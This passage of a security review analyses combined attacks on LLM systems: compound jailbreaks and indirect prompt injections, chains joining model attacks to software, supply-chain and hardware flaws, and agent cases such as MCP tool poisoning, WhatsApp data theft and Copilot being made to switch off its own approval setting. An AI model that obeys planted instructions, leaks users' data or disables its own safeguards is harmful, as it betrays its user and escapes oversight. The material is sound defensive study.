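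The obfuscation figures also rise oddly, from 72% at the third setting to 76% at the strictest, a difference of one prompt in 25. Wang attributes this to a blind spot in the added check. But an extra check cannot let through a message that the earlier checks have blocked, so either the strictest setting worked differently from its description or something went wrong.

Wang's advice to test defences against combinations is sensible all the same.

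### Faster without reaching much further

Peng, Rong and colleagues ran combined attacks on real models in *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, a paper for a 2027 conference. They studied jailbreaks that wrap a harmful request in a scenario, such as a story or a programming task. They looked inside three small open models for concepts that weaken refusal and had another LLM turn those concepts into scenarios.

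To find promising pairs, they used a score for the model's internal tendency to refuse. They artificially activated one concept at a time and recorded the average change in the score, Δ*ᵢ* for concept *i* and Δ*ⱼ* for concept *j*. Then they activated both together and calculated

Γ = (joint change) − Δ*ᵢ* − Δ*ⱼ*.

A negative Γ means two concepts together weaken refusal by more than the sum of their separate effects. For two pairs that Peng and colleagues examined closely in Llama-3.1-8B, Γ was negative across more than 96% of the range of activation strengths they tried. This is evidence that the concepts interact inside the model, but it does not by itself show that a prompt containing both scenarios will succeed more often.

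The prompts were tested with PAIR, an existing attack in which one model writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and revises the prompt for the next turn. By the end of the attack, the two combinations had success rates only 2.0 and 1.5 percentage points higher than the stronger part of each. All the final rates were close to 100%, which left little room for improvement. But one combination raised the success rate on the first turn by 28 points, and the other raised the success rate within two turns by 8 points.

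A combination's large advantage over a single technique on the first attempt can almost disappear after repeated attempts. Suppose a single technique works on 50% of attempts, a combination works on 78%, and every attempt is independent. After five attempts, the single technique will have worked at least once 97% of the time and the combination almost always, so the gap shrinks from 28 points to three. PAIR's attempts are not independent, because each builds on the last reply, but the gap still shrinks whenever both attacks eventually succeed on most requests.

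How much speed matters depends on the attacker's position. Someone with unlimited free accounts loses little by needing four turns instead of one. If the operator suspends accounts after a few refused requests, the first turn matters a great deal. It also matters to the sender of a hostile email, because the system may retrieve the email only once and the sender may never see the model's answer.

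The 28-point gain probably meets the more demanding standard too. If the stronger technique succeeds with probability *a* and the weaker with probability *b*, and the two are independent, combining them should add *b*(1 − *a*) to the stronger technique's success rate. Since *b* is no larger than *a*, this gain is at most *a*(1 − *a*), which never exceeds 25 points. A gain of 28 is therefore more than any two independent techniques would produce, provided that Peng and colleagues compared the combination with the technique that was stronger on the first turn. However, sampling error could account for the 3-point difference.

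The researchers also chose this pair as a showcase after screening combinations of the 25 scenarios most effective against Llama, so their wider test is a better guide to what to expect. For each of the three models, they built ten combinations from pairs with negative Γ and tried them with PAIR and with Crescendo, which leads a conversation gradually towards the harmful request. They compared these with the stronger scenario of each pair alone, with pairs chosen for their separate effects, and with random pairs. On the first attempt, the pairs with negative Γ did best in all six settings, but they beat the best alternative by only 2.5 to 5.6 points. When PAIR was used against Qwen3.5-9B, single scenarios overtook the combinations after the first attempt.

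Adding a technique can make an attack less effective. Peng and colleagues tested a tree-search attack that succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 62.5% of the time. Its success rate fell to 35.5% when they added scenarios that an LLM had written without any knowledge of the target's weaknesses, but rose from 62.5% to 84% with scenarios derived from Llama's internal concepts. Against GPT-5, PAIR succeeded 21.5% of the time on its own, 10% with scenarios derived from Qwen, and 49% with scenarios derived from another small model, Ministral-3-8B. An unsuitable scenario presumably distracts from the request or makes the prompt look stranger, so what is combined seems to matter more than how many techniques are used.

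### Several reasons for the same wrong action

Unlike jailbreaks, many indirect prompt injections do not have to overcome a refusal. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of techniques in such injections in *Beyond Instruction Override*. In these attacks, which they call task tampering, planted text was meant to change the outcome of an ordinary task that an agent was carrying out.

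In one case, a user asks the agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which lists an authorised refund of $899.99. The buyer's evidence lists the amount due as $1,074.99. The agent is supposed to pay a refund anyway, so the attack only has to change the amount.

There are 90 such cases in three simulated workplaces: an office, a software project and an online marketplace. Within each case, the task, the attacker, the place where the text appears and the harmful result stay the same, and only the reason given in the text varies. The text might contain a direct order to pay the higher refund, a false policy that requires it, or a threat of a bad consequence such as a reversed payment. It could also contain a claim that the system cannot process less, a reinterpretation of the recorded figure, or a false statement of what has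 been authorised. In total, 1,343 attacks used a single type of reason, and each case also had one compound attack that used several.

With no defence in place, the attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Model | Compound attacks | All single-reason attacks | Most successful type of single reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 32.2% | 22.6% | 31.4% (false rule) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26.7% | 16.8% | 23.3% (limited options) |
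| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.1% | 20.6% | 28.7% (false rule) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.2% | 11.0% | 13.8% (false state of affairs) |
| GLM-5 | 16.7% | 12.7% | 15.0% (false state of affairs) |
| Mean of the five | 21.8% | 16.7% | 21.2% (false rule) |

The compound attacks did somewhat better than the average single reason but no better overall than the best type of reason. They did slightly better than the best type on three models and worse on both versions of Claude, by more than seven points on Sonnet 4. One case changes a model's score by 1.1 points, so most of these differences amount to two or three cases.

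The comparison with the best type is slightly biased against the compound attacks, because the highest of six uncertain rates is likely to be inflated by chance. Also, not every type of reason fits every case. But in the 37 cases where all six types fit, the compound attacks still did no better, at 21.1% compared with 21.8% for attacks that used a false state of affairs as the reason.

Attacks that combined several reasons also succeeded much less often than they would have if each reason worked independently. If two independent reasons each worked 16.7% of the time, an attack using both would succeed 31% of the time, and one using three would succeed more often still. The combined attacks probably fell short because one precaution defeats every reason. An agent that takes the amount from the order record, as the user asked, will reject the false policy, the threat and the misstatement. In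 Zhang and colleagues' study of single-reason attacks on GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.5, when the agent openly considered the planted text and resisted it, it relied on the source the user had designated about 99% of the time.

A compound attack can do worse than other attacks, as it did in one dispute over a used camera, where the seller wanted the agent to refuse a refund. A text claiming that an authorised service centre had tested the camera and found no fault persuaded three of the five models. The compound text left out that claim and argued at length that the buyer's tests were informal and subjective. It persuaded none. The compound attacks were separately written texts, so their results don't show what would happen if someone added further reasons to a successful attack and left the rest unchanged.

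Zhang and colleagues came closer to that in another experiment. They kept the original claim word for word and surrounded it with supporting statements that were too weak to justify the harmful action by themselves. They ran these longer attacks on four models, behind a filter that tries to detect and remove planted text. Across the six types of reason, the added support raised the success rate by at most about one point and sometimes lowered it, by at most about two.

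The strongest evidence for compound attacks comes from the same filter, which cut the average success rate of single-reason attacks from 16.7% to 6.1%, but that of compound attacks only from 21.8% to 14.0%. In tests on two of the models, it completely removed at least 78% of texts that gave a direct order, but only 26–34% of those that misstated the situation or misread a record. A text with several kinds of reason is more likely to contain one that the filter tends to miss. Even so, an attacker who knew this could simply misstate the situation, which succeeded 12.1% of the time and worked better than compound attacks against Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5.

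### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

The success rates in the three studies are not directly comparable because each study counts a different event. Wang counts messages that get past a simulated filter, and combined attacks nearly always do. Peng and colleagues count an attack as successful if a small model gives a harmful answer at any point over several turns, which also happens nearly always. Zhang and colleagues count cases where an agent takes a particular wrong action during a legitimate task, which happens about a fifth of the time. How much a combination improves on its parts within each study is more informative than these rates, although there is little room for improvement when single techniques already succeed almost every time.

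The number of attempts can matter more than the technique. Zhang and colleagues ran each attack once, and a single attack that gave a reason other than a direct order succeeded in 17.3% of cases on average. When they counted a case as broken if any of three such attacks succeeded, the figure rose to 33.3%, compared with 21.8% for one compound attack. The 33.3% is below the 43% expected if the three attempts were independent, because the attacks tended to succeed on the same cases. A study that allowed its combinations more attempts than their parts would therefore find a benefit even if combining did nothing.

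Small samples make modest gains hard to detect. With 25 prompts, a measured rate of 76% is compatible with a true rate from about 57% to 89%, a range that includes the independence prediction for Wang's leading pair. A tester would need roughly 200 prompts for the single technique and another 200 for the combination to have a good chance of distinguishing 76% from 87%. Even with 90 cases, the task-tampering benchmark has a wide 95% interval, 16% to 28%, around the mean for compound attacks.

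Researchers also need a way to judge whether an attack succeeded. A program can easily check an amount or a recipient. When the harm lay in free text, such as the body of an email, Zhang and colleagues had an LLM answer a narrow yes-or-no question about it. Human annotators agreed with the automatic results in 173 of 178 judgements. Agreement was high, but the error rate of nearly 3% is larger than the 0.6-point difference between the compound attacks and the best single reason. Jailbreaks are harder to judge because an answer can look compliant and still be useless to the attacker. Combined scenarios may make judging even harder if they bury the answer in fiction or code.

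Researchers also have to choose which combinations to report, and that choice can produce an apparent effect where none exists. Ten techniques make 45 pairs. Suppose someone tested every pair with 25 prompts, and each pair had a true success rate of 87%. There would be about a 75% chance that at least one pair succeeded on all 25, and a paper that reported its best result would describe a combination that never fails. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the pairs with one set of prompts and measuring them with another. Peng and colleagues ran a similar check on the size of the library from which each attack draws its scenarios, because they had originally chosen that size using the same benchmarks as their main results. They chose the size again on a separate set of requests and then tested it on 50 others. Their scenarios had an average success rate of 93%, against 86% for those the LLM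 had written without knowledge of the target.

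## How attacks on the model combine with software, supplier and hardware flaws

The system around a model limits what a text-only attack can do. An attacker has to be able to write to a company's retrieval store to poison it, and has to get a request past any filter to jailbreak the model behind it. A flaw in ordinary software can make either step possible. A model can also help an attacker exploit a software flaw. Its output goes to databases, code interpreters and other people's browsers, so the attacker can use it to get text into places they could not reach directly.

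In *A Systems Perspective on Compound AI Threats and Countermeasures*, Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024) describe combining attacks on the model with flaws elsewhere in the system as a way to relax an attack's assumptions. A paper about an attack normally states what it assumes the attacker can already do, and an operator who has ruled that out may reasonably ignore the paper. Banerjee and colleagues looked for other flaws that would make the assumption true.

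### A database flaw that opens the retrieval store

PoisonedRAG, a well-known attack on retrieval, assumes that the attacker can place false passages in the store. This is realistic if the store copies public web pages, but much less so if administrators approve every entry. The 2024 survey noted that SQL injection could bypass this approval, and cited a flaw in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building LLM systems. *Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same research group, revisits the idea with a newer LangChain flaw, CVE-2024-8309.

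CVE-2024-8309 was a flaw in a component that lets people question a database in plain language. The model turns the question into a database command, which the component runs. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-8309 Detail*, the official US record, an attacker could use prompt injection to read, change or delete data without authorisation. The record calls this SQL injection, although the database was Neo4j, which has its own query language.

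A parameterised query would not have been enough here, because the model wrote the command itself.

The attack uses the model twice. First, the attacker asks a question that leads the model to write a false entry into the database. Later, an employee asks an ordinary question, the system retrieves the false entry, and the model repeats it. At that point the model is working as intended, answering from the company's own data. The attack is easiest to stop between these two uses, by giving the component read-only access to the database. The false entry then can't be written, whatever the model outputs, though the attacker might still be able to read other people's data.

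Assessors disagree sharply about how serious the flaw is. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-8309* rates it 4.9 out of 10 and lists the US database's score as 9.8. Red Hat, a software company, argues that LangChain's documentation already tells developers to restrict access, and that an attacker needs an exposed service that accepts users' input. The documentation is the stronger argument, but it helps only operators whose developers followed it. The need for an exposed service is not very reassuring, since most chatbots accept users' input. The severity also depends on the deployment, and a single score cannot cover both a read-only deployment and one where the model can delete everything.

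Banerjee and colleagues give no success rate for combining this flaw with PoisonedRAG. PoisonedRAG targets a store of text passages, whereas this flaw gives access to a graph database, so the combination would work only in applications that also take their answers from that database.

### From a chatbot's answer to an administrator's account

While testing a customer's live system, the security company Quarkslab started with an ordinary account and gained access to an administrator's. To protect the customer, Quarkslab demonstrates the attack on a replica, a fictional medical assistant with a substitute model.

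The team found that the chatbot would repeat text a user dictated, and that the application displayed the answer without neutralising any code in it. A browser may run such code as though the site's developers had written it, a problem known as cross-site scripting. A strict content security policy could have blocked the code, but the site did not have one. However, the code ran only in the team's own conversation, so this flaw alone did not let them attack other users.

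The site recognised logged-in users by a session cookie, a piece of data that the browser sends with each request. The developers had not made this cookie unreadable to code on the page, so the injected code could copy it, and anyone with a copy could use the site as that user. So far, though, the team could steal only their own cookies.

The server did not check who owned a conversation. Every conversation had a predictable web address, and any logged-in user could open it. This was a privacy problem for a medical service, and it also let the team send someone a link to a conversation containing the code. If an administrator opened the link, the attacker would get the administrator's session and control of the platform.

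An ownership check may not be a full repair, because administrators may have good reasons to open a user's conversation, for example because someone has flagged it. Making the cookie unreadable to code on the administrator's page would have prevented the session theft, but that code might still have acted in the administrator's name. Quarkslab mainly recommends treating the model as untrusted and validating and encoding every answer before displaying it. This would make the code harmless no matter who opened the conversation, without relying on the model to resist malicious prompts.

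The model added little to this chain beyond a false sense of safety. A developer who would never display a stranger's text without checking it may well trust the output of the company's own chatbot, even though a stranger can control that output.

### How many software flaws there are to combine

*Understanding Vulnerabilities in the Large Language Model Supply Chain*, by Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), analyses 529 vulnerabilities reported between January 2023 and October 2024 in 75 software projects used to build, run or connect LLMs.

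| Layer | Vulnerabilities | Share | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 266 | 50.3% | Applications and front ends (210) |
| Model | 226 | 42.7% | Logging and operations tools (124) |
| Data | 37 | 7.0% | Data indexing (21) |

The "model layer" is the software that trains, runs and monitors models, so a flaw there is a software flaw rather than a jailbreak. Logging tools make up more than half of the layer, and they are fairly ordinary web applications.

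The shares partly reflect where people looked. Of the 597 reports that Wang, Zhao and colleagues labelled before the final selection, 397 came from huntr, a site that pays people to find flaws in AI software. Four projects account for a third of the final sample. Retrieval systems had only nine vulnerabilities and plug-ins only four. They may be safer, but it is equally possible that there were fewer of them to examine or that they attracted fewer bounty hunters.

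The most common root cause, at 45.7%, was poor control of resources such as files, memory and network connections. More than half of these cases were path traversal, in which a program lets a user-supplied file name lead outside the intended folder. Another 25.1% came from passing text to a database, browser or interpreter without neutralising it, as in the LangChain flaw and Quarkslab's chain. Faulty access control accounted for 12.3%. The paper's itemised counts give slightly different shares, 42.7% for resource control and 14.4% for access control, but the order is the same.

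Of the 529 vulnerabilities, 28 (about 5%) are labeled as unchecked model output. This may be an undercount, because a flaw that runs harmful code written by a model could instead be labeled as code injection. Still, most of the flaws are of kinds that long predate LLMs, and an attacker could probably exploit many of them without involving a model. Software flaws that could help an attack on the model seem more common than flaws that need the model's help to exploit. However, the study counts individual flaws and does not show how often anyone has combined them.

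Wang, Zhao and colleagues found fixes for 300 of the vulnerabilities, or 56.7%. Of those fixes, 24 (8%) failed, which led to 34 further vulnerabilities. One failure was in LlamaIndex, another toolkit, which ran code that a model had written in response to a user's prompt. The developers' patch rejected code containing a particular suspicious pattern, but someone then found harmful code without that pattern. The link filter in EchoLeak failed in much the same way. The 8% failure rate is best treated as a minimum, since it includes only failures that somebody noticed and reported.

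### Compromised releases in 2026

Operators install most of this software from suppliers, who now also use LLMs. In December 2025, Cline, which makes a coding agent, began using Anthropic's Claude to sort incoming reports on GitHub, the site where Cline hosts its code. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that anyone on GitHub could file a report and that Claude could run commands on the machine that processed it. A report containing a prompt injection could therefore make Claude run an outsider's commands.

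The workflow had few permissions and could not change Cline's code, but it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the nightly workflow that published new versions. An attacker who used prompt injection to control the first workflow could tamper with the cache, get code into the publishing workflow and reach its credentials.

The researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act until Khan published it on 9 February, and then removed the workflow within 30 minutes. But staff deleted the wrong publishing token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February somebody used it to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which stayed up for about eight hours and installed an unrelated, harmless program on users' machines. Cline confirms the unauthorised release and the route an attacker could have used to reach the token, but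 does not establish that this person used that route. It also does not give the number of installations.

LiteLLM, which gives developers a single interface to many companies' models, had a much more damaging compromise in October. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that in May the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff noticed and removed the file but did not revoke the key. In October an attacker used it to enter the tool and take a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's code repositories. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used stolen access tokens both to submit malicious packages and to approve them, so the approval step was not an independent check.

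The malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0, was available for about two hours on PyPI, the main public index of Python software. Martin reports about 49,000 downloads in that time. The malware collected passwords and access keys. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes how it used Python's startup hooks to run whenever Python started, even for a program that never used LiteLLM. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models the accounts could access, as criminals do to run models at the victim's expense.

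The number of victims is unknown. Download counts are not a reliable measure, because one company's automated systems can download a package many times, and no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin wrote. None of the reported steps involved fooling a model, although the attacker first broke into a tool for running agents.

This was LiteLLM's second compromise of the year. In March, attackers had obtained its publishing credentials through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its own software. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions in the two and a half hours before PyPI blocked them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI had the upload and download records. LiteLLM's initial evidence suggested that the attacker had bypassed its release pipeline, the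 automated system that builds and publishes new versions. The company responded by building a more secure pipeline and signing its Docker images, one form in which it distributes the software. In October, by LiteLLM's account, that pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. A signature that shows which pipeline produced a release does not show that the code is safe if an attacker controls what goes into the pipeline.

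PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations in March automatically fetched the latest version. It recommends that developers lock the versions they use and wait, for example, three days before accepting a new one. A three-day wait would have avoided Cline's unauthorised release and both of LiteLLM's compromises. It would also delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises developers to scan for known vulnerabilities and accept the relevant updates sooner.

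### Searching for chains with Cascade

Knowing which of these flaws combine would help an operator decide which to fix first. *Cascade*, which Banerjee and colleagues published in March 2026, is a framework for identifying these combinations. They collected 100 papers on attacks against models, 100 publicly catalogued flaws in AI software, and a range of hardware attacks, then sorted them by the security property they violate: confidentiality, integrity, safety, availability or authorisation.

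They also sorted the attacks by what the attacker needs. A remote attacker can send queries and add files that affect only their own use of the system. A privileged attacker controls part of the system, such as the training data, the retrieval database, the scheduler or the list of available tools. A hardware attacker can measure or disturb the machines, sometimes with physical access. An attacker may start at one level and reach another. For example, a remote attacker may find a software flaw that gives them privileges, and may then gain access to the timers and counters that some hardware attacks require.

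The framework takes a target system, a goal and a level of attacker. It drafts an abstract sequence of weaknesses, chooses specific attacks that fit the components in use, and tests the resulting chains on the system until one works or time runs out. An LLM does much of the searching and changes its choices after each failure.

The paper does not report how often this search succeeds, or whether it finds chains that human testers would miss. Its examples show that the classification can describe a whole chain, such as one in which a malicious software package hidden in a shared model sends users' confidential queries to the attacker. It is still unclear whether the framework can find new chains without much human guidance.

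### Testing the 65.4% success rate

The main case study in *Cascade* concerns an attacker who wants a harmful answer from a protected system. The first step removes the query enhancer, a component that rewrites requests and so tends to spoil a carefully worded jailbreak. The second defeats the guardrail by means of a fault in its memory. The third overcomes the safety training of the generator, the model that writes the answer. Banerjee and colleagues calculate the overall success rate as

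0.973 × 0.82 × 0.82 = 0.654.

The 0.973 is the probability of causing the memory fault. The first 0.82 is the share of harmful requests that the guardrail then lets through, and the second 0.82 is the share for which the jailbreak works. Two other versions of the guardrail step give 0.574 and 0.750.

The multiplication is correct, but it leaves out the step of removing the query enhancer, which amounts to assuming that this step always works. The researchers list suitable software flaws but report no success rate for exploiting them. They also assume that the system is designed to let requests skip the enhancer when it fails. If the system refused requests instead, the attack would end there.

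The attacker must also run a program on the same physical machine as the guardrail, and the overall rate of 65% leaves out the chance of placing one there. If this placement and the removal of the enhancer each succeeded half the time, the overall rate would fall to 16%. Both 50% figures are invented for illustration, and the paper reports no measurements of either rate.

The 0.973 comes from a separate study of Rowhammer, a technique that changes bits in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring ones. Banerjee and colleagues did not measure how often an attacker could change the right part of a guardrail's memory at the right time. This may well be harder, since a user's request is in memory only briefly. For the fault itself, they cite a software tool that simulates errors in neural networks. The 82% for the guardrail therefore seems to describe what happens once the fault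 has occurred, and is little evidence of whether an attacker could cause it. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that the precise control this version needs is difficult in practice.

Multiplying the two 82% figures assumes that the guardrail and jailbreak steps succeed or fail independently. The guardrail figure comes from 50 prompts. If the jailbreak figure comes from the same 50, each step succeeded on 41 of them, and both could have succeeded on as few as 32 or as many as 41. Including the borrowed hardware figure, the overall rate could then be anywhere from 62% to 80%. Assuming independence gives a value near the bottom of this range, so the estimate could be too high or too low. Running the finished prompts through the whole system and counting the harmful answers would have measured the overall rate directly.

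The jailbreak rate of 82% was measured on only 50 prompts, so it is compatible with a true rate from about 69% to 90%. The paper uses 82% in its calculation but reports 80% in its text. With 80%, the result would fall only to 64%.

A more important limitation is the size of the generator, a Llama model with one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The researchers needed access to a model's internal parameters to create their jailbreaks, each of which took an average of about two hours on four graphics processors. They cite earlier evidence that such prompts can work on other models, but did not test this for their chain. The 65.4% is therefore a rough estimate for the last two steps against a small model, assuming the earlier steps succeed.

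It is also unclear how much the hardware attack adds. In a separate test, the undisturbed guardrail blocked 63% of the harmful requests that the generator had failed to refuse, so more than a third of those got past both without any tampering. An attacker who could keep rewording a request might not need the hardware attack. The case study still exposes a weakness in the design, which is that the guardrail and the generator work from separate copies of the request and the system assumes the copies are the same.

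### Hardware combinations that remain laboratory results

The guardrail attack in *Cascade* is a proof of concept, and neither paper by Banerjee and colleagues documents a criminal attack on a deployed LLM system that combined a hardware flaw with an attack on the model. *Cascade* also gives an example of membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The attacker normally has to train imitation models to do this. Someone who could connect a device to the victim's machine might instead read the model's confidence values as they passed between components, but the paper reports no success rate for this method.

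The 2024 survey describes three further combinations based on published laboratory work. In the first, the attacker uses hardware signals such as power use to infer a model's architecture, then trains a copy on the model's answers. In the second, the attacker analyzes the model to find the few bits whose alteration would do the most damage, then changes them with a Rowhammer attack. The analysis makes the hardware attack much more useful because random changes to a model with billions of parameters may have no noticeable effect. In the third, a malicious software package signals when each layer of the model starts running, which makes timing measurements less noisy.

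The survey also discusses more elaborate attacks, including one that would run a model on a sabotaged chip that copies its parameters. It reports no experiments or success rates for these attacks, and some require physical access to the hardware. They are better read as possibilities for designers to consider than as evidence of current risk.

The guardrail attack might become practical sooner through ordinary software bugs. Banerjee and colleagues list bugs that could corrupt memory in the same way as Rowhammer, including one in software for running Llama models. An attacker who found such a bug unpatched would not need a hardware attack, and operators could prevent this by updating their software.

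## How shared context and delegated authority turn bad text into actions

Someone who can influence an agent may not need stolen or leaked credentials, because the agent's user has already signed it in to her accounts. By contrast, Quarkslab's attack depended on stealing an administrator's session, and the attackers who compromised LiteLLM in October used a leaked key.

### One sentence in three systems

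Suppose a supplier's email contains a hidden instruction to forward last month's invoices to an outside address, and the model always obeys it.

An employee who pastes this email into a plain chatbot takes little risk, because the chatbot cannot access the invoices or send anything. At worst, it writes a strange summary or advises her to forward the invoices, which she would still have to do herself.

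A read-only assistant can search the company's files, so it may find the invoices and put them in its answer, but that answer goes to the employee, who was already allowed to see them. Data can still leak because "read-only" assistants often have some way of contacting the outside world. EchoLeak sent data out through an image in the answer, and Reprompt used Copilot's ability to fetch web pages.

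If an employee's agent can send email, a malicious sentence in the text it reads could make it find invoices and forward them. If it can also buy things, a similar sentence could make it place an order. Permission to run code is broader, because a program can do almost anything the employee's account can do on that computer. Removing the email tool from an agent that can run code may achieve little, since a few lines of code can also send data.

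A model that follows 1% of injected instructions may be more dangerous in an agent that runs code than one that follows 50% of them in a chatbot, because the harm also depends on what the system allows the model to do.

### How the deputy becomes confused

Norm Hardy described the original confused deputy, a compiler, in 1988. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it recorded statistics about its use. The same directory held the company's billing records. A user without access to those records told the compiler to save some output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. The compiler had authority from both the company and the user, and nothing in its command to write the file showed which it was using.

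An agent usually gets its authority from the user. When an employee connects her mailbox, the mail service issues a token, a piece of data that lets the agent act as her. The token works equally well for answering one customer and for forwarding the whole mailbox, because it does not record what she wants done.

The agent then reads an email from a stranger, who has no authority, and the model processes it in the same context window as the employee's request. The system loses track of the difference when the model writes a tool call. The call contains a function name, a recipient and a message, but no record of whether the recipient came from the employee or the stranger.

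Finally, the mail service reads the token, checks that the employee may send email, and sends the message. This check works correctly, but it confirms only that she is allowed to send the message. The agent's designer also needed to know whether she wanted to send it. Stronger passwords would not help, because the request comes from her account.

Hardy's remedy was for the user to give the compiler the authority to write to a file along with the file's name, so that the compiler could not use the company's authority on the user's behalf. This is hard to copy in an agent because the stranger has no separate connection through which to supply authority. The stranger's words become part of the input the model uses to produce its next action for the employee.

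### Tools that are acceptable separately

An administrator might approve a web reader, a document search and an email tool after inspecting each one separately. The web reader has no access to private data, the document search cannot contact outsiders, and the email tool sends only what it is given. Together, they give an agent the lethal trifecta of exposure to untrusted content, access to private data and a way to send that data out. Because the tools share a context window, a sentence on a web page can determine what the agent searches for and where it sends the result.

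The number of such combinations grows quickly as tools are added. If four tools bring in outside text, three others read private data and two more send data out, there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations with one of each. A third sending tool raises the number to 36. An administrator who reviewed the original nine tools one by one would not have examined any of the 24 combinations. Removing both sending tools would eliminate all 24, while removing one of the four that bring in outside text would eliminate only six.

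Real tools are rarely this specialised. An email tool reads strangers' messages, has access to private ones and sends new ones, so it can provide all three elements by itself.

### Malicious tool descriptions

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a standard way for an AI application to connect to outside programs, called servers, that offer tools. It makes tools easy to combine. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one directory listed more than 18,000 servers about a year after MCP was introduced.

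Each server describes its tools, and the client application puts these descriptions in the context window. The model is supposed to take guidance from this text, although an outsider wrote it. The security company Invariant Labs named the attack that exploits this "tool poisoning" in *MCP Security Notification*.

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how text from one server can make an agent misuse its access to another. The agent was connected to a legitimate server for the user's WhatsApp account and to an attacker's server that offered a fact-of-the-day tool. The tool's description was harmless when the user approved it, but the attacker's server replaced the description the next time it started. The new description instructed the model to redirect outgoing WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and add the user's chat history. When the agent next sent a message, it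 included the history and sent both to the attacker.

Approving tools one at a time could not catch this. The user had approved a description that was no longer in use, and the client did not tell her it had changed. The fact tool never had to run, so she was never asked to approve its use. She was asked to approve the use of WhatsApp's own function for sending messages, which she trusted. The request showed an unfamiliar phone number and a short greeting, and she would have had to scroll right to see the stolen chats.

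A client that asked for approval again whenever a description changed would have exposed the switch, but it would not protect a user who approves a malicious description at the start without reading it. Invariant Labs points out that isolating the attacker's server from the rest of the computer would not have helped, because the server's code did nothing harmful.

Isolation is still useful against other attacks. OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* records a flaw in a program that connects a computer to WhatsApp. Any program running under the same user, including another MCP server, could exploit the flaw to send messages and attach private files. An attacker with a server on that computer could therefore have done this without influencing the model.

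Two days after publishing the demonstration, Invariant Labs added a version without a malicious server. A stranger sent the user a WhatsApp message, and the agent read it while listing her chats, followed the injected instructions and leaked her contacts. This attack was somewhat harder, because the wording that had worked in a tool description failed until the researchers made it imitate the format of WhatsApp's results. They suggest that models may give less authority to a tool's results than to its description. Even so, the attack worked on an agent connected to only one server, which its user had every reason to trust. Harvey's *WhatsApp Messages on Android Expose New Gemini AI Security Risk* (June 2026) reports a similar attack by SafeBreach Labs, in which Google's Gemini followed instructions hidden in a WhatsApp notification.

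An attacker can also use a tool description to steal the conversation. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) demonstrates this with trigger phrases in the description. This is less noticeable than making the assistant run commands.

Invariant Labs, which sells protection against such attacks, gives no success rates. Huang and colleagues cite a larger test that used tools from 45 real servers and 20 models. Poisoned descriptions succeeded up to 72.8% of the time, and every model refused fewer than 3% of them. The models are now old, but the low refusal rate is unsurprising because these attacks often involve actions that an agent performs every day.

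Huang and colleagues tested seven clients and found that five passed tool descriptions to the model without checking their text. They conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. However, six of the seven clients used the same model, so the results can show that clients differ, but not that they differ more than models do.

### Why coding assistants are exposed

Coding assistants read bug reports, documentation and source code written by strangers. They often work on computers that hold passwords and access keys, and they run programs to check whether code works. A company would lose little by preventing an AI office assistant from running code, but a coding assistant that couldn't run code would be far less useful.

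Assistants can also edit files, including some that may control the assistant itself. Johann Rehberger, the researcher who had reported the earlier image leak to Microsoft, found such a flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Copilot could change a project's files without asking the programmer, but it normally needed approval to run a command. One of those files held the editor's settings, including a setting that turned off the approval requests.

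An instruction hidden in source code or on a web page could therefore get Copilot to change the setting and then run commands on the programmer's computer. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-53773, and Microsoft fixed it in August 2025.

Both of Copilot's original permissions were defensible. It could edit files without asking, which seems reasonable because a programmer can review and undo an edit, and it needed approval to run commands. Together, however, these permissions let it run commands without approval. An agent should not be able to change its own restrictions, but preventing this requires identifying every file that affects them, including files that belong to other programs.

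### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

Anthropic's Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that can read pages and act on them using the accounts its user is signed in to. In April 2026 the security company LayerX found that the extension accepted instructions from anything running on the claude.ai website, without checking which program had sent them. Any other extension could exploit this to control Claude. LayerX called the flaw ClaudeBleed.

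Anthropic responded in May by limiting such outside requests to nine fixed tasks. Three of them had Claude read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. Others used outside services, and TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* mentions changing sales records in Salesforce. This was an improvement because attackers could no longer write the instructions. But Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* explains that the change did not restrict who could request the tasks.

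In July, The Hacker News (2026) reported that another security company, Manifold Security, had found that a forged click could start these tasks. A browser records whether a person or a script produced a click, but Claude's extension did not check this. Another extension that could run scripts on claude.ai could therefore forge the user's click and start a task.

Manifold classifies this as indirect prompt injection, but that stretches the term because Anthropic wrote the instructions. The attack worked with every model offered. The confused deputy was the extension, which treated a script as the user before the model received anything. Even a model that never followed hidden instructions would have carried out the forged task.

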